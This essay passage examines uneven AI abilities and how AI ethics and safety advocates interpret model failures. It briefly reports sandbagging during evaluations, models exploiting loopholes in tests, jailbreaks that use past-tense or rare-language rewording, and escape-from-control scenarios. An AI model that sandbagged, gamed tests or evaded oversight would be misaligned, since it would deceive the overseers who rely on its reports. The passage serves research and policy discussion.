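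### Clocks, puzzles and a car

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts the olympiad gold medal with results on ClockBench, a test with 180 analogue clock designs and 720 questions. People read valid clocks correctly 90.1% of the time, while the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, scored 50.6%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, whereas the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

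Models also have different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the AI Index's ranking of chatbots by human votes that month, scored only 8.9% on the clocks.

The clock gap was much wider when ClockBench appeared in September 2025, with a top score of 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The best model closed almost half of that gap with the human score in about six months. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation because most of the test is private. The March figures predate the frontier models of late 2026, so they don't show whether the rest of the gap has closed.

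Another test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, the best models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In April, Metz reported that an average, untrained person could solve all the puzzles and that the leading AI systems had mastered none. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. Within eight months, AI models had closed most of a gap that had looked like a basic difference between people and machines.

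Metz also describes a failure that showed up without a specially designed test. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. Walking is good advice for most errands of 50 metres, so the models may have followed the usual pattern and missed the detail that made it wrong. The mistake is revealing, but Metz doesn't say how many questions Weeraman tried or how often the models got this one right.

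### Why some skills lag behind

Metz's main explanation is the familiar one that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which favours mathematics and code over creative writing or philosophy. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives the example of arranging children's summer camps, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score in a way a model could learn from.

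Clock reading doesn't fit this explanation. A program can draw any number of clocks and grade the answers automatically, so difficulty checking answers didn't stop developers from training on them. Perhaps they hadn't tried very hard, since few customers need a chatbot to read a clock. If so, ease of checking affects how quickly a gap can close more than it affects where gaps appear.

For other skills, training data hardly exist. The internet records what people do online but contains comparatively little about the physical world. The AI Index reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in one simulated test but only 12% of real household tasks, although homes are unpredictable, which would make the real tasks harder even with plenty of data. Office work can also lack data. Toner describes a colleague who manages a university centre's finances and has to know which guidance is out of date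 and whom to call for an exception. Very little of that knowledge is written down anywhere a model could access it.

Weak perception is a better explanation for the clocks. Toner shows that models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* suggests that the difficulty may lie in reasoning about the picture instead of about text. Some of its early results support this. The ordinary version of Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, but the version trained to write out its reasoning scored 14.4%. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, with 32.8% for its chat version and 11.1% at a high reasoning setting. Longer reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the image, although these versions may differ in other ways too.

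The AI Index also describes a study in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar styles but not on distorted dials or thinner hands. The report interprets this as evidence that the problem is less the training data than the difficulty of combining several visual cues. That is possible, but the 5,000 pictures covered only a few styles, and more varied pictures might have helped.

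Failures at letter counting have a simpler cause. A model receives text as tokens, each represented by a number, so the individual letters are not in its input. In an example from *Jagged Intelligence*, an anonymous wiki entry, a model may receive "strawberry" as two tokens, "str" and "awberry". To count the r's, it must have learned how each token is spelled. If it first writes the word out letter by letter, the letters become separate tokens that it can count. The same weakness probably contributed to models' trouble with the AIME problems whose letters Golikov and colleagues scrambled.

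Some of these causes are much easier to address than others. A reasoning model can get around the token problem by spelling words out, and a developer who wants a model to read clocks can produce training pictures cheaply. Models would take much longer to learn which administrator to ring, because somebody would have to collect that information separately for every organisation.

### Will the unevenness last?

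Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the unevenness of AI competence reflects something basic about language models. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she writes that their strange failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, so we can infer a lot from an exam result. Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI. Judging competence by a bar exam, for example, assumes that the candidate has not memorized a large part of the internet. She attributes the inconsistency to how models learn, as passive predictors of text without bodies, curiosity or anything they care about. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

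Mitchell's criticism of exams is well supported, as is her criticism of accuracy scores that don't show how a system reached its answers. She cites a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. Her evidence that the failures are inherent is weaker. Her main example is Apple's kiwi problem, but such distractors did almost no harm in one later test. Typing errors would have been a better example, since they still lowered GPT-5.4's scores. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to square with her explanation, because that test was designed around unfamiliar problems and the models improved without acquiring bodies or curiosity. She could reply that developers had worked on that particular kind of puzzle and that the models would do just as badly on the next kind.

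Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives a mathematical reason why failures might remain prominent even as models improve. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. The model is reliable near a pylon and unreliable in the middle of a long span. Suppose that spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is

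0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If a cautious user who accepts an average of up to 6 metres relied on the first figure, they would cross when they shouldn't.

In the full model, tasks are points on a line, and the AI has the right answers at points scattered at random. At a distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at either end and greatest in the middle, and it averages X/6 over the gap. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but a task chosen at random falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The user's expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) for a gap of average length.

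Gans then makes the known points denser, to represent a larger or better-trained model. The gaps all tend to shrink, but long gaps remain just as long relative to short ones. He uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. The result depends on new knowledge arriving at random along the line, whereas developers choose what to work on. The table shows what happens if they add known points in different places.

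| Change | Spans in metres | Average span | Average that the user experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Every span halved | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One pylon added in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One pylon added in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last two rows have the same average span, but the added pylon helps the user much only when it is in the long span. Developers are adding pylons to short spans if they mostly improve mathematics and code because those are easy to check, and to long spans if they work on known failures. Halving every span leaves the relative unevenness unchanged but lets the cautious user cross, because unevenness matters less once even the weakest skills are good enough.

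Unevenness also matters less to people who can see it. Gans shows that even a poor model would be worth having if users knew where the long spans were, because they could use the AI only on the short ones. The consultants lacked this knowledge. Gans argues that acquiring it by trial and error is slow when there are many kinds of task, and a new model may make it out of date.

The doubled exposure to long gaps also depends on comparing users with a benchmark that counts every gap equally. A benchmark drawn at random from a company's own work would not have this bias. Gans's revised version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), makes the more general point that a company does worse than the benchmark suggests when the tasks it uses most are the ones the system handles worst, and better when the mix is the opposite. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish scores for each category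 of task, so that organisations can weight them to match their own work.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects less trouble. He told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and Metz adds that many weaknesses Karpathy and others had noticed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026. The *AgentPerturb* results weakly support this view, since the three most capable agents lost less on average than the rest.

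Toner describes a stronger argument for the same conclusion, which is that once AI can do AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner thinks this could be right, but that unevenness may well continue for a long time. The causes of unevenness suggest one reason why. An automated researcher would still need to find out whether a change had improved the weak skill. It could do that in minutes for clock reading, but might wait years to learn whether a model's business strategies had worked. Toner's position doesn't depend on slow progress, because AI could eventually surpass people at nearly everything but do so years apart for different skills, with large effects on the world in the meantime.

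### What would decide between them

To find out whether AI competence is becoming more even, researchers would have to choose a broad range of skills before testing any models, then give several generations of models new questions on each skill. They would have to choose the skills first because tests like ClockBench were created only after models were found to be bad at something. Scores on such tests have a lot of room to rise, and can rise even while other gaps go unnoticed. The tests would also need to be hard enough that the best models don't get the maximum score, and to include several versions of each question, so that a good average can't hide failures when a question is changed slightly.

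Suppose an AI model makes errors on 4% of tasks in its best area and 40% in its worst. If its successor makes errors on 2% and 20%, the gap has halved in percentage points, but the error rate in the worst area is still ten times the rate in the best. Gans's model predicts roughly this pattern. Error rates of 2% and 4% would support Imas, and 1% and 38% would suggest that progress was confined to what models already did well.

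Mitchell's view needs a different test, because she expects poor generalization to show up in new places as old gaps close. Each year, people who haven't seen the models' answers could write a few hundred tasks that most adults find easy, in areas that no existing benchmark covers. If she is right, the leading models should keep failing many more of these tasks than people do, even after they can read every clock. Their failure rate should fall towards the human rate if AI competence is becoming more even.

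## Why do AI ethics and AI safety advocates read the same failures differently?

When a language model fails a task that looks easy, AI ethics advocates tend to conclude that companies are selling products that don't work well enough, and AI safety advocates that nobody can reliably predict what these systems will do. Both conclusions can be right, but they lead to different policies.

AI ethics here means work that prioritizes addressing the harms AI already causes, holding companies accountable for them and exposing exaggerated claims. AI safety means work that prioritizes reducing severe risks from more capable systems, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Many people care about both. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two prominent critics of AI hype, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Kapoor as a writer and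 Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report covers both invented legal citations and biological weapons.

Ethics and safety advocates often disagree about a failure because they are testing different claims. Ethics advocates usually want to know whether a product works, so they count failures against it. Safety advocates are usually asking whether a system is unable to do something dangerous, and a failed attempt doesn't show that it is unable.

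Suppose a model judges 99% of benefit claims correctly and produces a working cyberattack in 5% of attempts. On 100,000 claims it makes 1,000 errors, any of which could deprive someone of their income. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of at least one success. The model may therefore be too unreliable for the benefits office with a 1% error rate, and it is unsafe in the hands of an attacker even though 95% of its attempts fail.

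### Failures as present harms

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that language models learn only the form of language, because their training text doesn't contain the meanings people attach to it. The paper calls these models "stochastic parrots" because they put words together according to probability. People readily see meaning in fluent text, so they may trust it when they shouldn't. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

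AI ethics advocates also use altered tests as evidence. Researchers had removed accidental clues that models relied on, and Bender and colleagues took the results to show that "no actual language understanding is taking place". That conclusion is too strong, because using a shortcut on one test doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding everywhere, and the experiments covered only models that existed by early 2021. Their theoretical argument about form and meaning doesn't depend on test results, so higher scores can't settle it either.

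Their point about accountability is more durable because it would apply even if the model understood every word. When people make a claim, others can hold them responsible for whether it is true, but synthetic text can circulate without anyone taking that responsibility.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) begins with the simpler complaint that many AI products in use do not work. It describes Brian Russell, one of more than 20,000 people whom an automated system in Michigan wrongly flagged for unemployment fraud. Russell had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. To classify such failures, the paper examines 283 cases from a public collection of AI incidents and controversies.

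| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Researchers claimed that software could predict criminality from a person's face |
| Poor engineering | Idaho calculated disability benefits with a formula based on records so faulty that its developers had to discard two-thirds of them |
| Failure after release | Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with advice on what not to do |
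| Misleading claims | Amazon promoted face recognition with match thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said that police should use 95% or 99% |

Only the third kind closely resembles what perturbation studies test. A model could handle every rewording and still be useless for predicting crime from faces, because faces don't contain the information. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often AI products fail, because Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed and caused harm. But a person who loses benefits has a complaint regardless of the average error rate or whether newer models are better. Ethics advocates can therefore make their argument without denying that AI is improving.

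Raji and colleagues also argue that warnings about powerful AI can distract from such cases. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power to warn about it. They call the fear of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature" because a system would have to work before it could become too capable to control.

This was a judgement about timing, and progress since 2022 has weakened it. They also say that the fear presumes an industry that "can get AI systems to execute on any clearly declared objectives". Safety researchers generally worry that developers cannot do this. Bengio and colleagues note that the goals used in training capture only part of what developers want, and that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. A model that finds a loophole has failed to do what its developers intended, but it has also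 shown some skill.

The change in scope of the International AI Safety Report is weak evidence that concern about future AI has displaced concern about present failures. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems. But Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other work on these broader harms, including work by a United Nations panel, and they kept a chapter on unreliable products.

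### Averages and the people they leave out

The ethics critique also applies to benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general tests of AI to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. Its main objection concerns construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The makers of GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding", chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. Success on those tasks, however impressive, isn't the same as understanding language in general.

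Averages can also hide failures that fall on a small group. If a system is right for 98% of the people in a group that makes up 95% of its users, but for only 60% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 96.1%. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% about Ethiopia. The Ethiopian result would barely affect the overall score on a benchmark made up mostly of American questions.

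These gaps matter more when companies use test results in advertising. In January 2021, Microsoft described a model's score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone towards general AI. Raji and colleagues recommend tests for specific uses, audits, and separate error rates for different groups.

They are right that no finite test can represent every task, but broad measurement can still be useful. A rise in scores on many tests that different people built for different purposes is better evidence of broad improvement than a rise on any one of them. Such a rise still wouldn't show whether a particular group of users had benefited.

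### Failures as lower bounds

According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), safety tests give only a lower bound on potential risks, because testers can't always bring out a model's full abilities. A model's performance on a test of a dangerous ability can therefore understate its competence. A determined attacker might improve that performance by giving the model a strategy and a voting system, as researchers did with the Tower of Hanoi.

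Chance is another reason to doubt that a failed test shows a lack of ability. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average will fail 100 attempts in a row 37% of the time. Models can also score below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report experimental examples of this and say that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

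This reasoning could become an excuse for never accepting reassuring evidence, because if a failure proves nothing, no test can lower anyone's concern. How much a failure should reassure people depends on how likely the test was to reveal the skill, so failing a thorough test should count for much more than failing a quick one. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous skill, and their test never gives a false alarm. If the test would reveal the skill 80% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers their estimate to about 8%. If it would reveal the skill only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 26%.

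Success on a test also doesn't always set a lower bound on real danger. A model might answer exam questions about viruses without being much help in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluations of biological and chemical risks underestimate or overestimate the danger, since most assess a single tool rather than a whole real-world process. Even so, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

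### Dangerous in one field and weak in another

A system can be dangerous without being good at everything. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an agent's entire task. That weakness offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants the agent's help can close the pop-up.

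Weaknesses matter more in scenarios where an AI system escapes human control, because nobody is helping it. The system would have to hide its behaviour, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it, and a serious weakness in any of these could make it fail. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at relevant ones. They also said experts disagree widely about how likely such a scenario is.

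*General Reasoning in LLMs*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, treats failures of reasoning mainly as evidence about when dangerous general AI could arrive. If language models can't reason in general, and making them larger or adding tools can't fix this, such AI is at least one breakthrough away. According to the page, it is hard to imagine an AI system staging a coup if it can't schedule a meeting with copies of itself. On this view, a fundamental limit would be good news because it would mean more time, but it wouldn't show that the danger will never arrive.

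Brittleness can also be dangerous in itself when it affects a safeguard. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have bypassed this training by putting the request in the past tense or writing it in a language that is rare in the training data. These perturbations resemble those that lower scores on mathematics tests, but the resulting error is a dangerous answer.

Standard tests may miss such problems. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. An ethics advocate would see a defective product, while a safety advocate would see an evaluation that failed to detect a change in behaviour. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety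 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes Bengio's broader concern that safeguards are not keeping up with the technology.

### People who cross the line

Gary Marcus thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Marcus), he calls the chances that language models like Claude or o3 will reach it "truly remote". Even so, he told the US Senate in May 2023 that he wanted strict rules for AI. He asked for safety reviews, similar to those for new drugs, before companies release AI widely, and for an agency with the power to recall products. He also doubts that anyone can achieve "alignment" or "safety" without reliability.

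His position is consistent because an unreliable system can do great damage if people put it in charge of something important. But his position depends on people trusting the system too much. If every buyer knew how unreliable it was, many would keep it away from important decisions, and the case for regulation would rest more on protecting third parties.

Safety researchers also publish failures. Members of the team that discovered the reversal curse had been studying whether a model could use facts from its training to recognise that it was being tested. A model that can't recall a fact in reverse may be less able to do this, so the failure was relevant to a safety question. It also counted against claims that the models reasoned as people do.

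Narayanan and Kapoor draw different policy conclusions from unreliability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread slowly through high-stakes work, partly because it must first become dependable at that work. They expect this to give institutions time to adapt, so they favour resilience (preparing society to withstand and recover from harm) over restricting powerful AI to a few developers. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and could make society more fragile.

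Their argument is strongest for uses where failure harms the organisation that adopts the system. It is weaker for attacks, since a criminal may be satisfied with a tool that usually fails. Resilience could still reduce the damage from attacks that succeed.

Distrust of company claims also appears on both sides. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people are concerned about severe AI risks, says that readers should treat the documents accompanying new models as advertising. It objects to a write-up that mostly repeated Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities. This is close to the ethics critics' complaint about benchmark scores in marketing, but the advertised ability here is dangerous, so a company that exaggerates it could mislead people assessing the risk as well as customers.

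### How people read Apple's puzzle study

The Apple study of June 2025 found that reasoning models failed once puzzles passed a certain size, and it was quickly used as evidence for much larger claims. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025), published on 9 June, had a subheading that called the study "pretty devastating", a phrase Marcus had used, and said it raised doubts about the race to match human intelligence. The headline did not indicate that the "complex problems" were four kinds of puzzle, or that reasoning models had done better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles.

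The next day, the Guardian published an opinion article by Marcus, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. He wrote that the study "resoundingly rebuts" the hope that making models bigger would solve their problems. But Apple's study mainly compared models with and without written reasoning. It didn't test models that differed only in size, so it couldn't refute that hope. Marcus also concluded that we can never fully trust generative AI, which is a prediction about all future systems based on results from a few existing ones.

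Marcus was in one respect more careful than many who agreed with him, because he told readers that many people also fail with eight disks. But the Guardian article left out the remark about safety and reliability from his earlier post, so newspaper readers got his case against the hype without his reason for thinking that unreliable AI is a safety problem.

*Complete Accuracy Collapse*, an article in the critical newsletter Cybernetic Forests, said the study "proves" that reasoning models aren't doing much reasoning. But it also reported that these models had an advantage on medium-sized puzzles, which is hard to explain if the extra reasoning does almost nothing. The technology site 9to5Mac saw the study as a useful challenge to words such as "thinking", and described the models as extending patterns until they reach something plausible. The results fit that description, but they also fit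 a model that reasons and then loses its place in a long procedure.

Some people who dismissed the study were no more careful. Many shared Alex Lawsen's joke reply as if it were a serious refutation. Willison, who thought the study had received too much attention, said he had skimmed it and seen enough good rebuttals not to examine it further. Marcus called the objections "nitpicking" in a follow-up post, although some of them concerned puzzles that Apple later removed.

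Lawrence Chan, by contrast, reran part of the study before criticising it in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan called the work sloppy but said that it overclaimed no more than the average paper at a machine-learning conference. Chan also places the study in a sixty-year history of arguments that neural networks have fundamental limits. Because earlier arguments were wrong, there is reason to be cautious about the latest one, but it could still be right.

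A commenter pointed out that the study's appendix could mean that the largest river-crossing puzzles used a bigger boat, which would have made them solvable. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading and added a footnote. Apple later removed the puzzles, which suggests that Chan's original objection was correct, but Chan was right to acknowledge the doubt. Another commenter, who had not read the study and did not plan to, wrote that without Chan's summary they would probably have counted it as a little more evidence for their existing doubts about language models.

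One reader of Marcus's post reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight disks. Another reported a success with nine but wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted its model to pass. These few successes are weak evidence against a measured failure rate.

The study had little to do with either group's main concern. A model's illegal disk move harmed no one, unlike an error that takes away someone's benefits or gives them bad medical advice, and moving disks is not a dangerous skill. To draw conclusions about harm or danger, readers had to assume that the same weakness would appear in a use that mattered to them.

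### What each reading asks of policy

The ethics reading leads most directly to rules about products. Raji and colleagues argue that existing US law offers several remedies when AI doesn't work. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the company meant to deceive, and buyers may be able to sue under a product's warranty. Product liability law was less certain when they wrote in 2022, because no court had held a software maker liable under it for a defective program. They also recommend certification, internal audits and performance requirements in purchasing contracts.

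Safety advocates put more weight on what a system could do if misused. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends that developers publish test results from before and after adding safeguards. If a model has dangerous abilities but consistently refuses to use them, a company may be able to offer it safely through its own service with suitable restrictions. Releasing the model's parameters would be unsafe, because users could remove the safeguards. If the model has no dangerous abilities even without safeguards, its failure to refuse matters less.

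Bengio and colleagues don't recommend specific policies, but their evidence is relevant to most of the options. The table compares the case for each policy under the two readings.

| Policy | Case from present harms | Case from severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing in realistic conditions | Checks whether a product works, and for whom | Can reveal dangers that standard tests miss |
| Reporting of incidents | Documents who has suffered harm | Gives early evidence of new risks |
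| Disclosure of training data | Helps outsiders find bias and hold developers accountable | Helps outsiders judge whether a model learned dangerous knowledge |
| Legal liability | Compensates people for defective products | Gives developers a reason to prevent harm to others |
| Withdrawal of products that don't work | Stops the harm directly | Helps only if the failure itself is dangerous |
| Limits based on dangerous abilities | Does little about faulty everyday products | Can delay a release until safeguards are adequate |
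| Limits on open-weight models | May make outside scrutiny harder | Prevents releases that nobody can recall |

Both readings support the first four policies and could also support compulsory perturbation tests. A regulator could require a company to test a medical chatbot with reworded versions of the questions it must answer and the requests it must refuse. Testing the questions would protect patients from bad advice, and testing the requests would make the model harder to misuse.

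The remaining policies leave gaps when used alone. A rule against products that don't work wouldn't stop a model that reliably finds vulnerabilities for criminals. A limit based on dangerous abilities wouldn't help a tenant whom a simple screening program has wrongly linked to an arrest. A more reliable agent is better for customers but could also carry out a longer attack.

Policymakers also have more evidence about some harms than others. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The dilemma is real for dangers that have not yet occurred, but it is much less of an obstacle to helping people like Brian Russell, whose losses are already on record.
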